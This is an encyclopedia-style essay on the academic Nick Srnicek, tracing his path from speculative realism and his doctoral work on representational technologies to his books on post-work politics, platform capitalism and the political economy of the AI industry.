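# Nick Srnicek: career, books and research on artificial intelligence

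## From philosophy and international relations to King's College London

Nick Srnicek, born in 1982, is a Canadian writer and academic who works on the digital economy and the politics of artificial intelligence at King's College London. Readers outside universities know him mainly for four books. *Inventing the Future* (2015, with Alex Williams) and *After Work* (2023, with Helen Hester) argue for a society with less compulsory work. *Platform Capitalism* (2016) examines how digital companies make money, and *Silicon Empires* (2025) examines the contest over AI among companies and states. People who follow AI read him mostly for his work on its political economy, including who owns the technology, who earns from it, and what governments can do about it.

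Srnicek trained in politics and philosophy, not economics. His King's College London staff page, *Nick Srnicek*, lists a BA in psychology and philosophy and an MA in political science from the University of Western Ontario, and a doctorate in international relations from the London School of Economics (LSE). Much of his later work is about profits, rents and investment, and he came to those subjects from questions about what a complex system is and how anyone can act on one.

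Srnicek had already taken up those questions in his master's thesis, *Assemblage Theory, Complexity and Contentious Politics* (2007). The thesis is about ontology, the assumptions researchers make about what kinds of things exist. Srnicek examined two positions common in political science: social constructivism, the view that the social world is the product of shared ideas and practices, and critical realism, the view that real structures lie beneath observable events. He argued that both rest on assumptions their defenders cannot justify. He proposed replacing them with the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze's idea of the "assemblage", a whole made of unlike parts (people, tools, rules, places) that hold together for a time and can separate or recombine. He then applied the idea to recent research on contentious politics, which covers protest, rebellion and similar conflicts.

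### Speculative realism and the blogs

In the years around Srnicek's master's thesis, much philosophical discussion moved onto blogs, and he wrote one called The Accursed Share. In July 2008 he joined a new group blog, Speculative Heresy. The Charnel-House's *Speculative Heresy* (2008), a notice by another invited writer, gives the blog's subject as "non-philosophy", the project of the French thinker François Laruelle.

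The blog was part of the scene around speculative realism, a philosophical movement from about 2007 which held that thought can reach a reality that does not depend on human minds or language. The movement saw most European philosophers since Immanuel Kant as its opponents. Kant argued that people know things only as they appear to a human mind, not as they are in themselves. Quentin Meillassoux called the general form of this position "correlationism", the view that we have access only to the relation between thinking and being, never to either alone. Against it, he pointed to scientific statements about the time before humans existed. If we can know the world only as it appears to someone, it is hard to say what a claim about a world with nobody in it describes.

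Meillassoux, Ray Brassier, Iain Hamilton Grant and Graham Harman spoke at the first speculative realism event, at Goldsmiths College in London in April 2007. *The Speculative Turn* (2011), an anthology edited by Levi Bryant, Srnicek and Harman, brought this group together with better-known thinkers such as Alain Badiou, Slavoj Žižek and Bruno Latour. Bryant and Harman were already publishing philosophers, and Srnicek was a doctoral student. The three editors all kept blogs and had never met in person. In the introduction they complained that continental philosophers had spent decades on texts, discourse and culture, and were poorly equipped for ecological crisis and the spread of technology into daily life.

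In his own chapter, "Capitalism and the Non-Philosophical Subject", Srnicek tries to draw some politics from Laruelle's work. Laruelle held that philosophers share a procedure, which he called Decision. A philosopher first separates something given in experience from the conditions that make it possible, then joins the two in a unity and treats that unity as if it had been there from the start. The result is circular, because the philosopher has settled in advance what will count as real, so everything confirms the system.

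Srnicek argued that capitalism has the same structure. The cooperation of very many people produces capital, which then organises that cooperation and comes to look like its cause, until every activity appears as material for profit. In his account, protest is so often absorbed because protesters act within terms that capitalism has set. He used this argument to criticise Antonio Negri and Michael Hardt, who placed their hopes in the "multitude", the creative mass of people whose cooperation capital depends on. Srnicek objected that they defined the multitude by its relation to capital, so its creativity continues to sustain capital. He instead posited a multitude that is real prior to any such relation and therefore always keeps the capacity to refuse.

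This move has a serious drawback, which Srnicek admitted. A multitude that escapes every description cannot be called a class or a movement, and nobody can say what it should do. A realist system of this kind, he wrote, "offers no positive vision for politics". The analogy is also a problem, because the same remedy need not work on a form of argument and an economic system just because both are circular. The chapter contains theory and a little history but no economic evidence. Unlike this essay, his later books are full of demands and proposals.

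The chapter follows Brassier's reading of Laruelle, and Srnicek thanked him for help with it, but by then Brassier had disowned the movement. In a February 2011 interview with the journal Kronos, reposted as *Ray Brassier interviewed by Marcin Rychter*, he said the movement "exists only in the imaginations of a group of bloggers". He did not consider the internet suitable for serious philosophical debate, and he accused the bloggers of exploiting impressionable graduate students. The blog Progressive Geographies, in *Ray Brassier interview* (2011), picked out the passage as the most astonishing in the interview.

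The remark is exaggerated as history, since the Goldsmiths event took place and Brassier spoke at it. The doctrines he then attacked, a mixture of actor-network theory and the belief that mind pervades nature, also seem closer to a hostile description of Harman's and Bryant's views than of Srnicek's chapter. But he had a point about how loose the label was. Bryant and colleagues themselves wrote that the original group was already fragmenting, and that it was difficult to find explicit positions shared by all their contributors.

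### Representing complexity

Srnicek did his doctorate at the LSE between 2009 and 2013, under the political theorist Kimberly Hutchings. His research moved from whether thought can reach reality at all to the more practical question of how officials and organisations get a usable picture of systems too large for anyone to see.

An early version of the answer appeared in May 2011, when Srnicek wrote up a paper for the International Studies Association as a series of posts on the blog The Disorder of Things, *What We Talked About at ISA* (2011). He started from the urban theorist Kevin Lynch, who had studied how people find their way around a city by building a mental map, and how planners can help by placing landmarks. The critic Fredric Jameson extended the idea from the city to society. A "cognitive map" in his sense lets people work out where they stand in the whole economic system. Jameson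 thought people could once do this from local experience, until globalisation made it impossible.

People then fall back on poor substitutes. One of Srnicek's examples is the conspiracy theory, which blames a single culprit for a process that has none. Another is the comparison of government debt to household debt, which applies a familiar experience to a system that works differently. Jameson looked for a remedy in dialectical thought and in art. Srnicek rejected dialectical thought as unsuited to the kind of system that complexity science describes, and art because it does not have to meet the standards of scientific inference. He turned instead to technology, such as climate simulations, software that draws diagrams of global finance, and automated monitoring of electrical grids.

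Two readers objected in the comments. One found it naive to treat technology as the simple solution, and thought dialectical thinking was better at grasping contradiction and change. The other doubted that people need a picture of the whole, since they get through social life on simple rules of thumb. The second objection is reasonable for ordinary life, but it is weaker for the kind of actors the thesis was concerned with, such as relief agencies and central banks, which must act on systems that no rule of thumb covers.

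Srnicek's *Representing complexity* (2013) uses the term "representational technologies" for tools that make a complex system intelligible and so open to manipulation. He argued that political actors increasingly use them because the systems they face have become too complex for individuals and institutions to understand unaided, and that this expands power in new ways. He took the idea that power has to be built out of material things from actor-network theory, which studies how people and objects act together. Earlier researchers using this approach had mostly studied infrastructure, while scholars of international relations had written about weapons and communications. Srnicek argued that representational technologies deserve the same attention.

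This put him in dispute with constructivists in international relations, who explain what states do by their ideas, norms and identities. Srnicek agreed that states act on representations of the world, but he objected that the standard accounts are idealist because they treat these representations as products of discourse alone, when the means of producing them are increasingly material. For example, governments argue about climate change in words, but they learn about it through observation networks and supercomputers.

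He also set out to revive a moderate version of technological determinism, the view that technology drives social and political change. In the strong version, a given technology produces a given kind of society. In Srnicek's version, people still make choices, but existing technology helps determine which political behaviour is possible and how further technology can develop.

In the last part of *What We Talked About at ISA* (2011), Srnicek illustrates his argument with crisis mapping. Kenyan bloggers built the best-known software, Ushahidi, in 2007 and used it during the violence that followed an election. Anyone could send a report by text message or Twitter, and the system placed it on a map that aid agencies and people in the crisis could see. Agencies could direct supplies with a better picture of local conditions, and residents could find medicine or relatives nearby without waiting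 for instructions. Volunteers did most of the mapping in Haiti, but by the time of the Libyan war in 2011 the United Nations' humanitarian office was asking for it.

Crisis mapping also has limits. False reports spread as easily as true ones, and the governments of Sudan and Iran had traced and arrested people who sent information. Srnicek saw a conflict between making information public, keeping the sender secret and checking that the sender is reliable. He thought mappers could ease any one of these problems, but not all three at once. In Libya, a select group saw the full map in real time, while the public version ran 24 hours late. Some mappers accepted reports only from people they already trusted, and Srnicek remarked that this dependence on reputation counts against technological determinism. Two years later he was defending a moderate form of it. The two positions are compatible,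 but only because the later one is moderate. Most of his evidence came from Patrick Meier and others heavily involved in crisis mapping, who had reason to think well of it.

Srnicek's undated talk *The Eyes of the State* examines a second case, closer to his later work on capitalism. Central banks use computer models of the economy to help set interest rates, and for years the main type has been the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. In its usual form, the model represents an economy with a single point of balance, to which it returns after an outside shock. A modeller who starts from this assumption will ask which shock caused a slump. An economist in the tradition of Hyman Minsky, who thought that finance creates its own instability, would ask which institutions could contain that instability, and a Marxist would ask about crises built into the system. Srnicek argues that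 a DSGE modeller cannot ask these last two questions, which narrows the bank's options.

This is his most persuasive example, because the route from the tool to the policy is visible, but it is also the one to which a constructivist has the best reply. Economists believed in a single equilibrium before they coded it into their models, and Srnicek himself explained the spread of monetarist models in the 1980s partly by policymakers' wish for new ways to fight stagflation. He also said that central bankers consult surveys and several other kinds of model, and adjust the results by judgement. He cited what he called anecdotal evidence that investment banks draw on economists such as Minsky for their forecasts and use DSGE models mainly to guess what the central bank will do. Other tools were therefore available, and the central bank must have kept to its own partly out of habit and training.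 This does not refute a moderate determinism, but it leaves open how much the tool itself shapes policy.

Srnicek ended the talk with a proposal that is absent from the essay on Laruelle. He said that if planners can intervene in a complex economy without making matters worse, models of this kind might serve democratic and post-capitalist ends. He offered this as a wager and a research programme, and gave no working example.

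### Teaching posts and King's

Iver Neumann and Alex Preda examined the thesis, according to *Dr Srnicek, I Presume?*, published on The Disorder of Things in December 2013. While at the LSE, Srnicek had also been an editor of *Millennium*, a journal of international studies. The journal's 2012 conference was on materialism in world politics and included a workshop on actor-network theory. The Disorder of Things listed Neumann among the workshop's speakers.

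According to *Nick Srnicek*, an entry in the online reference wiki Monoskop, Srnicek joined the geography department of University College London in 2013 as a teaching fellow in geopolitics and globalisation. Before moving to King's, he also taught at the University of Westminster, the University of West London and City, University of London. In 2017 he took a permanent post in the Department of Digital Humanities at King's, where he was one of twelve new members of staff that year.

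King's College London lists Srnicek as Senior Lecturer in Digital Economy, though some online biographies still give his earlier title of lecturer. He supervises doctoral students on the digital economy, the geopolitical economy of AI, anti-work politics, postcapitalist futures and digital development. His first-year teaching introduces how the digital economy arose. Later modules cover how countries and companies use technology to build international hierarchies, and his master's teaching includes large language models and their place in geopolitics. He is on the Autonomy Institute's board of advisors and holds an honorary professorship from the University of Buenos Aires, where he lectured on political economy and new technology during his first visit to Argentina.

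## Automation and the case for less work

Srnicek closed his talk on central banks with the hope that planners could turn the tools of capitalism to democratic ends. His work with Alex Williams is based on the same hope. Williams is a British sociologist who has written extensively on hegemony, the influence a group gains when others come to treat its ideas as common sense. While Srnicek was finishing his doctorate, the two published *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) on the website Critical Legal Thinking. It became the founding text of left accelerationism, the view that the left should take over and redirect the technology capitalism has produced rather than resist it.

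### What the manifesto wanted to accelerate

Srnicek and Williams argued that capitalism was holding technology back, with companies fighting over patents and selling slightly better versions of the same gadgets. The economist John Maynard Keynes had forecast in 1930 that people would eventually work three hours a day, but work had instead spread into the rest of life. Srnicek and Williams wanted technology to develop faster, once it no longer had to serve profit. The left would keep the existing systems of production, finance and logistics and put them to common use.

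They also wanted the left to learn economic modelling and data analysis. Their example was Project Cybersyn, in which Salvador Allende's government in Chile tried to run a socialist economy using computers. They attributed its failure to the political and technical limits of the time. They held that the left needs technology to win social conflicts but that technology achieves nothing without political action, a view in line with the moderate determinism of Srnicek's thesis.

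The term "accelerationism" came from the critic Benjamin Noys, who used it in 2010 for an idea he opposed, that the only way out of capitalism is to push it further. The idea's best-known exponent was Nick Land, a British philosopher who in the 1990s looked forward to capitalism producing a machine intelligence that would leave humanity behind. Srnicek and Williams accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They wrote that capitalism moves fast but within limits that never change, while acceleration in their sense includes a choice of direction. Land left that choice to the market, but they wanted to give it to a legitimate authority under collective control, working alongside looser networks.

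Srnicek returned to Land in a 2017 interview with Artem Gureev, *Beyond Endless Winter* (2018). He said that Land's early work had made a philosophy out of capitalism's victory over the Soviet Union. He pointed out that growth, wages and labour productivity had all been slowing since the 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with the view that capitalism endlessly accelerates. But ageing populations and the shift of work into services can also slow an economy, so the slowdown does not prove the manifesto's own claim.

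By then Srnicek and Alex Williams had stopped using the word "accelerationism". Srnicek said in 2017 that it had become too popular, and that they did not want everything to go faster anyway, since a shorter working week lets people slow down. He told Gureev that the term was useless because it could mean anything to anyone. He also rejected the usual division into left and right accelerationism because it implies that he and Nick Land share a project.

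### Folk politics

*Inventing the Future* (2015) grew out of the Occupy movement, whose protest camps spread from Wall Street around the world in 2011 and then collapsed. Srnicek and Williams had taken part in such movements and wanted to know what had gone wrong. They blamed "folk politics", activists' habit of turning to whatever is immediate. This habit leads them to prefer the local to the large-scale, protest to long-term planning, and personal participation to institutions.

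Srnicek and Williams contrasted it with the Mont Pelerin Society, an international network of free-market thinkers that first met in 1947. Its members spent decades developing policies and building think tanks, so they had a programme ready when the crises of the 1970s left governments looking for new ideas. Srnicek and Williams wanted the left to build a similar network.

The blog The Disorder of Things held a forum on the book in November 2015, and several contributors thought it undervalued local protest. Sophie Lewis and David Bell (2015), in *(Why We Can’t) Let the Machines Do It*, pointed to Indigenous peoples, whose politics is necessarily local and often consists of resisting the enclosure of land. Srnicek and Williams had accepted that resistance can matter in some circumstances, but had not explained how to recognise them. Aggie Hirst and Tom Houseman, two lecturers in international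 politics, thought the plan would have a technology-loving elite lead everyone else.

Srnicek and Williams replied in *Reinventing the Future* (2015) that folk politics is necessary but insufficient, and that it is a problem only for projects as large as overcoming capitalism or climate change. They did not count the Black Panthers' local health, education and food programmes in the United States as folk politics, because the programmes were part of a strategy against racism and capitalism.

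They also denied wanting a permanent leadership. They imagined a loose network that would include some closed and hierarchical groups, none of which would dominate. Leadership would move around, as it had in Black Lives Matter, where it passed from people posting a hashtag to the residents of Ferguson and then of Baltimore.

They were gentler in this reply than in the manifesto, where they had written that the failure of such politics was "built-in from the very beginning". The hostility their critics saw was real. The reply also makes the concept of folk politics harder to apply. If a food programme's underlying strategy decides whether it counts as folk politics, nobody can identify the fault from a movement's methods alone. People defending a piece of land may also succeed without any strategy for ending capitalism.

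By 2017 Srnicek could point to the Spanish party Podemos and to Momentum, a network of activists around Britain's Labour Party, as closer to what he wanted. He told Gureev that both combined central organisation with initiative from below, though he called them experiments to learn from rather than models to copy.

According to Viewpoint Magazine's review, *The Future Has Already Happened*, the publisher sent a copy of the book to every member of Labour's shadow cabinet, and a few days later the shadow chancellor, John McDonnell, promised "socialism with an iPad". The reviewer thought it strange that a device on sale since 2010 represented the future. Owen Hatherley wrote in the London Review of Books that the book, like Paul Mason's *PostCapitalism*, revived things the left had given up in the late 1960s, such as technological optimism and drafting programmes.

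Ian Lowrie, reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, called its positive proposals persuasive in a passage that Penguin Random House quotes to promote it. Nathan Heller discussed the book in a 2017 New Yorker essay on whether protest has any point.

### Surplus population and the four demands

Srnicek and Williams based their proposals on the claim that capitalism produces a growing surplus population of people who cannot find formal paid work and get by on small benefits, informal work or crime. They argued that the main cause in rich countries is automation, while in poorer countries it is still the older process by which farming families lose their means of subsistence and have to look for paid work. They expected automation to become a serious problem in poorer countries too. They listed growing slums, mass imprisonment and deadly borders among the consequences.

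Their answer was post-work politics, which aims to make people less dependent on paid jobs and reduce the time they must spend working. They demanded full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) and a weaker work ethic.

The demands depend on each other, largely because of wages. An employer buys a machine when it costs less than the workers it would replace. Srnicek and Williams argued that cheap labour in poor countries, in prisons and in the home was holding automation back. A shorter week makes labour scarcer, and a basic income lets people turn down bad jobs, so both push wages up. Higher wages make machines worth buying, and the machines' output allows hours to fall again.

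Automation alone would leave displaced workers with nothing to live on, and a basic income would be hard to fund by itself as people worked less. The demands include weakening the work ethic because voters who believe that income must be earned through effort are unlikely to approve a payment large enough to live on. Lewis and Bell, who endorsed all four demands, added that making them together makes it harder for governments and employers to adopt one and discard the rest.

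The weak point in Srnicek and Williams's strategy is that it covers only Western countries. They limited it this way because they did not think two white Western men should tell everyone else how to proceed. That modesty is reasonable, but they also wrote in their reply that full automation is possible only when there is no cheap labour left to exploit, which means raising wages worldwide. While wages rise in only one part of the world, employers can move production elsewhere instead of buying machines.

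Lewis and Bell raised the related problem that the machines depend on dangerous, badly paid mining, which seemed far from being automated, and on prisoners who assemble circuit boards. Srnicek and Williams answered that the demand for full automation was partly a demand to end such exploitation.

They conceded more to Joseph Kay, a writer on climate change, who had found almost nothing about ecology in the book. They had considered including a chapter on it for nearly a year but left it out. They defended the book by citing estimates that the United States would use 20 per cent less energy if it adopted European working hours. Those estimates support a shorter working week but do not cover the energy that full automation would need.

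### Were the forecasts too high?

According to Fiorella Lecoutteux's review for Peace News (2015), *Inventing the Future* forecast that 47 to 80 per cent of existing jobs would be lost within two decades. More than half of that time has passed, and job losses have not come close to that scale.

The lower figure matches one that two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, published in 2013. They estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk because machines might become able to do them. The estimate did not cover whether employers would buy the machines, which by Srnicek and Williams's own reasoning depends on wages. Gavin Mueller (2019), in *The Palace of the Future Is Nearly Complete*, recalls the panic the figure caused among policymakers and unions, but wrongly describes it as a prediction that 47 per cent of jobs would be gone by 2030.

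The economic historian Aaron Benanav made a fuller case against such forecasts in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020). He agreed that the world has too few good jobs, but he blamed slow economic growth. Manufacturers worldwide have had too much capacity since the 1970s, he argued, so output grows slowly and the economy creates few jobs even if machines improve at an ordinary pace. If automation were destroying work on a large scale, output per worker should be rising fast, but it was not.

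In 2017 Srnicek had pointed to the same slowdown in productivity. He and Williams could reply that they had already described cheap labour as stalling automation, and had made full automation a political demand for that reason. This defends their demand but not their forecast. It also brings them closer to Benanav, because on either account machines were not the reason most people without secure work lacked it.

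### Housework and *After Work*

Care was a larger gap in the programme. Lewis and Bell argued that the demands prioritised work done mainly by white men, while women would keep doing work that economists hardly measure, such as wiping a child's nose. They also doubted the suggestion that robots might take over intimate care. Srnicek and Williams agreed that their four demands would not end male domination at home, and that a post-work movement would also have to be feminist.

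Srnicek was already writing a book on the subject with Helen Hester, a scholar of gender and technology at the University of West London. In a talk that Srnicek and Williams quoted, Hester had criticised other post-work writers for wanting machines to abolish the work associated with men while praising the work associated with women. She observed that women's work would then multiply as men's ended. *After work* (Hester and Srnicek, 2023) extended the argument for less work to social reproduction, the paid and unpaid work of feeding, cleaning, raising and caring for people.

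They first had to explain why a century of household appliances had freed so little time. According to a review in Boston Review, they report that full-time housewives in the United States did 52 hours of housework a week in 1924 and 55 in the 1960s. Each task took less time, but standards rose, so someone who could vacuum a room in half the time was expected to vacuum it twice as often. They cite a 1940s advertisement in which a customer is delighted that a washing machine leaves her free to do other housework.

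Other studies support the figures for housewives. *Less Work For Mother?*, in Invention & Technology, reports that housewives in later surveys also did 50 to 60 hours of housework a week, and women with full-time jobs did 35. In Britain, *‘Elbow grease and yellow soap’* (Horrell and Humphries, 2026) found that ordinary women's hours of housework rose substantially between the late eighteenth and the mid-twentieth century, so the increase began long before the electric washing machine.

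How much time spent on household work has changed depends on which tasks and which people are counted. Allison Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, notes that women's time on cooking, dishwashing and laundry clearly fell over the twentieth century. The economist Valerie Ramey also counted shopping, household finances and care, and found that hours per person rose by two. Within that average, American women of prime working age did about 18 hours a week less in 2005 than in 1900, while men did about 13 hours more.

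Appliances therefore did little to reduce the hours of housework for women who stayed at home, but many women took paid jobs. In *Death of the breadwinner*, an extract from the book, Hester and Srnicek compare how this happened in different countries. Sweden helped women into full-time jobs, mostly in fields such as childcare and nursing. Britain and the Netherlands steered them into part-time and temporary work. The United States opened more jobs in male-dominated fields to women, but largely not to poor women, less educated women or women of colour.

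Hester and Srnicek would drop some housework altogether, such as ironing, and move much of the rest out of the private household. The reviewer in The Irish Times' *After Work* (2023) explains their three main terms:

- "Communal care" is care that the state funds, so that less of it falls on the nuclear family.
- "Public luxury" means reviving common spaces and sharing some domestic work.
- "Temporal sovereignty" is control over one's own time, including what the authors call "the freedom to determine the necessary".

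*After Work*, by Srnicek and Helen Hester, cites as a precedent the public canteens that Britain ran during the Second World War, which served nutritious meals and hung art from Buckingham Palace on the walls. According to Publishers Weekly, the book also cites the collective housing of early Soviet Russia, which had shared laundries.

They answer doubts about automating care by turning to the people concerned. Paid carers often name parts of their job that a machine could usefully do, and in surveys pensioners are more open to robots in elder care than other groups are. Some old people also suffer abuse from human carers. This is good evidence that the general public's unease is not enough reason to refuse automation. It does not show that the robots would work, or that a care home would use the time saved for conversation instead of cutting staff.

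The Boston Review reviewer was not persuaded about communal living. Shared spaces can be unpleasant, and a reader who values a private kitchen may conclude that some housework is worth keeping. Hester and Srnicek accept that nobody can impose collective living from above. They want people to share the remaining unpleasant work fairly but do not say whether that means equal hours or equal tasks. The reviewer added that some people will refuse their share, and that making them do it conflicts with the freedom the book promises. That is a real difficulty, but it counts for less when their proposal is compared with the present, when custom and lack of money already compel many women to do the work.

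### AI and employment

Srnicek's view of AI has changed a good deal. In 2017 he told Gureev that the main technique of machine learning was giving dwindling results, and that another "AI winter", a slump in progress and funding, was quite possible. The slump did not come, and in a 2026 interview with The Blockchain Socialist, *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice*, he called AI transformative and said programmers had changed their whole way of working within a few months.

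He still expects AI to spread through the wider economy more slowly than people who extrapolate from programming suppose. One possible reason, based on the 2015 argument about wages, is that employers gain more by automating the work of highly paid programmers than that of low-paid cleaners and carers.

According to the host's summary of another, undated interview, Extrapolate's *AI, Capitalism and the Future of Work*, Srnicek expects more surveillance, insecure work and exploitation, rather than total job loss, unless politics changes. He explained to The Blockchain Socialist how surveillance is linked to replacing workers, citing a news report that Meta was recording its employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and eye movements. A company needs such records to train an AI agent to do the same job. He therefore expected disputes over how employers deploy AI to become prominent within a year.

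He also wants to keep working hours in the discussion. The interviewer suggested that if AI makes workers 20 per cent more productive, as AI executives claim, the working week should be a day shorter. Srnicek agreed. Producing five days' output in four would actually require a gain of 25 per cent, but the principle is the one he and Williams defended in 2015.

Some people in technology now talk of a "permanent underclass" and are hurrying to make money before AI ends upward mobility. Srnicek thinks they overestimate the speed of change, though he finds the fear understandable. He said the left's task is to prevent such a class from forming, through workplace struggles and a support system that guarantees everyone the means to live.

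Research from 2025 fits his expectation of slow diffusion for most workers, but less well for young ones. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to chatbots and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in those occupations kept their jobs. Both studies predate the changes in programming that Srnicek described in 2026, so they test his view only against earlier tools.

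The American result is a problem for his reliance on workplace struggles, because young people whom no firm has hired cannot bargain over surveillance and layoffs as employees can. Keeping them from becoming an underclass depends much more on guaranteed support.

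## How digital companies make money, from platforms to AI

A guaranteed income for people without work needs funding, and a few technology companies own much of the new wealth. In *Platform Capitalism* (2017), a short book that first appeared in 2016, Srnicek examined how such companies make money. He proposed treating them as firms that must make a profit to survive competition, and setting aside their founders' ideals and political ambitions.

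### Cheap money and a new raw material

Srnicek's account starts with the surplus of manufacturing capacity since the 1970s, which Benanav later used to explain the shortage of good jobs. Factories offered poor returns, so investors looked elsewhere.

The response to the 2008 financial crisis gave investors more money to invest. The US Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 5.25 per cent in August 2007 to almost zero by December 2008. Central banks around the world also created money to buy bonds and other assets, and by early 2016 they had bought more than $12.3 trillion worth. Safe investments then earned so little that hedge funds and mutual funds invested in unproven technology companies. High unemployment also left people willing to drive or run errands for low pay.

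Cheap money explains why investors took risks, but Srnicek attributes the platforms' success with it to data. He defines data as recorded information that something happened, as distinct from knowledge of why it happened. He compares data to oil because companies have to extract and refine both before they are useful. A traditional manufacturer learned little about a product after selling it, whereas a platform owner provides the place where people search, travel or talk, and can record what they do there.

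Platforms also benefit from network effects, which make a service more useful to each user as others join. People join Facebook because their friends are on it, and every search helps Google improve later ones. Owners often attract users by giving one service away and charging for another, as Google does with free email and paid advertising. Owners also set the platform's rules. Uber presented itself as a neutral marketplace, but it raised fares ahead of expected demand and showed passengers cars that did not exist. Srnicek concluded that platforms tend towards monopoly. At the time, Google and Facebook were taking 76 per cent of online advertising revenue in the United States.

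### Five types of platform

Srnicek sorted platforms by how they make money, though a large company such as Amazon can belong to several types at once.

| Type | Source of income | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Selling advertisers access to likely customers | Facebook, which got 96.6 per cent of its revenue from advertisers in early 2016 |
| Cloud | Renting out computers and software | Amazon Web Services, which had revenue of nearly $8 billion in 2015 |
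| Industrial | Providing the systems that link machines, factories and suppliers | Siemens, with its MindSphere platform |
| Product | Renting out goods instead of selling them | Rolls-Royce, which charges airlines for each hour they use an engine |
| Lean | Taking a cut from work done with other people's labour and property | Uber |

Data is also useful outside the internet industry, as Rolls-Royce's engine business shows. The company earned little on its engines. Maintenance had profit margins about seven times higher, but outside firms could compete for that work. By renting out engines and fitting them with sensors, Rolls-Royce kept the maintenance work and gained information that no outside firm had.

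In *On Value and Labour in the Age of Platforms* (2022), Andrea Miconi objects that writers apply the word "platform" indiscriminately to companies as different as Facebook and Uber. Srnicek's five types of platform partly answer this objection, and he left out Apple because it mainly sells phones. But he defined a platform as something that connects groups of users, and Rolls-Royce fits that definition only because he counted machines as users.

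Srnicek's forecasts had mixed results. He expected lean platforms such as Uber to fall apart within a few years because they lost money and depended on investors. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, yet Uber reported its first annual operating profit as a public company in 2023. Industrial platforms, which he took more seriously, did not all prosper. General Electric expected its Predix platform to triple its revenue of $5 billion by 2020, but scaled the business back.

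Policymakers took an interest in this work. Srnicek contributed to the 2019 *Digital Economy Report* of UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, which examined who captures the value of data and what that means for poorer countries. In 2021 he and Annabelle Gawer, a management scholar whose research on platforms he had cited in the book, wrote *Online Platforms: Economic and Societal Effects* for the European Parliament.

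### Unpaid labour or rent?

Most users of Google and Facebook pay nothing, yet both companies are very profitable. One explanation is that the users are unpaid workers, whose posts and clicks the companies sell. The idea goes back to the Canadian media theorist Dallas Smythe, who argued that television audiences work for advertisers. Autonomist Marxists later applied it to the internet.

Srnicek gave several reasons for rejecting the idea that users' online activity is unpaid labour. Labour in Marx's sense takes place under competitive pressure to produce more in less time, and nobody feels that pressure when messaging a friend. If all social life were already labour for capital, companies would not need to build platforms to capture it. He also argued that a vast new supply of unpaid workers should have lifted the world economy, which was instead stagnating.

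The argument from stagnation is the weakest. By Srnicek's own figures, the technology sector produced only about 6.8 per cent of the value added by private companies in the United States, so even very profitable exploitation there might not noticeably affect global growth.

In a later chapter, *Value, rent and platform capitalism* (2021), he proposed rent as the alternative. On this account, Google makes money from advertising by analysing data and charging businesses to reach the right customers, not by selling the data, so its profit comes out of what those businesses earn. The chapter therefore treats platforms as part of capitalism's long stagnation rather than a way out of it. Jathan Sadowski similarly argues in *The Internet of Landlords* that companies that replace sales with subscriptions are in effect landlords to their customers.

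Some writers go further and conclude that such companies are leaving capitalism behind. Cole Sansom, in the review *Poor Circulation* (2026), names Yanis Varoufakis and Jodi Dean among them. Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, calls the new system "technofeudalism" and its main asset "cloud capital". According to an account in New Left Review, earlier capital goods were tools for production, while cloud capital is a tool for changing behaviour, and billions of users add to it through unpaid labour. The thesis therefore relies on the idea of free labour that Srnicek rejects.

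The critic Evgeny Morozov had attacked earlier versions of the thesis in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). He argued that capitalists have always used seizure and state power as well as wage labour, so relying on the first two does not make a company feudal. He also pointed out that Google invests heavily in producing what it sells. Nick Dyer-Witheford and Alessandra Mularoni, whose book Sansom reviews, build on *Platform Capitalism* to argue that Big Tech became dominant through innovations in circulation, the stage at which goods reach their buyers.

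Srnicek is closer to Morozov than to Varoufakis, because he argues that platform owners compete and must keep investing to survive. Later events support this view. The largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI equipment to keep up with each other, whereas a feudal lord could collect dues for generations without improving the land.

### The AI stack

Srnicek's *Silicon Empires*, published in Britain in October 2025 and in the United States in January 2026, examines who will profit from that spending. It divides the AI industry into a stack of four layers.

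The bottom layer is hardware, mainly chips that very quickly perform the calculations neural networks need. Srnicek puts Nvidia's share of this market at 92 per cent. The next layer is infrastructure, the data centres where companies connect tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 64 per cent of the global cloud market, which covers much more than AI.

Competition is far greater in the third layer, the models. In this layer, 96 firms released 182 new foundation models in 2023, which are large general-purpose systems that others build on. Applications such as ChatGPT form the top layer, where companies are still trying out many approaches and no clear business model has emerged.

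The two market-share figures predate the book, and the figure for Nvidia probably overstates its control. Srnicek notes that people underestimate Google's own chips, TPUs, because Google does not disclose how many it uses. The supply of these chips to other companies has since grown. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors have committed $34.5 billion to provide the AI developer Anthropic with TPU systems that will draw more than a gigawatt of power.

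### Four strategies of capture

AI resembles electricity in that almost every industry can use it. The profits from such technologies tend to come late, once someone has turned them into products for particular industries. Governments could pay for the early stages of the internet and semiconductors because they did not need a quick return, but AI companies do. Ben Wray's review for Jacobin, which mundo1phone reposted as *How big tech companies learned to stop worrying and love the bombs* (2026), sets out the four ways in which, according to Srnicek, companies try to solve this problem:

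- Amazon follows an infrastructure strategy. It rents out computing power, so it gains as AI spreads, whichever model is most popular.
- OpenAI follows a frontier strategy. It tries to keep the most advanced general model, which other companies then adapt to their own needs, and it has to bear the enormous cost of staying ahead.
- Google follows a conglomerate strategy. It does its own research, runs its own infrastructure and makes products for particular industries, including health care.
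- Meta has followed an open strategy. It published the trained parameters of its Llama models so that outside developers would improve them and Meta could use the improvements.

Most companies combine these strategies, as Toni Čerkez notes in the review *AI interregnum* (2026). Companies can also abandon a strategy. Srnicek told The Blockchain Socialist in 2026 that Meta had not published its newest model. He thought training might have become too expensive for open release to make financial sense.

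Large companies can also capture value by investing in smaller ones. Čerkez, citing the book, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI in 2023. In a related practice that Srnicek calls "control without ownership", a large company hires away a start-up's staff without buying the start-up, and so avoids regulators' scrutiny of mergers.

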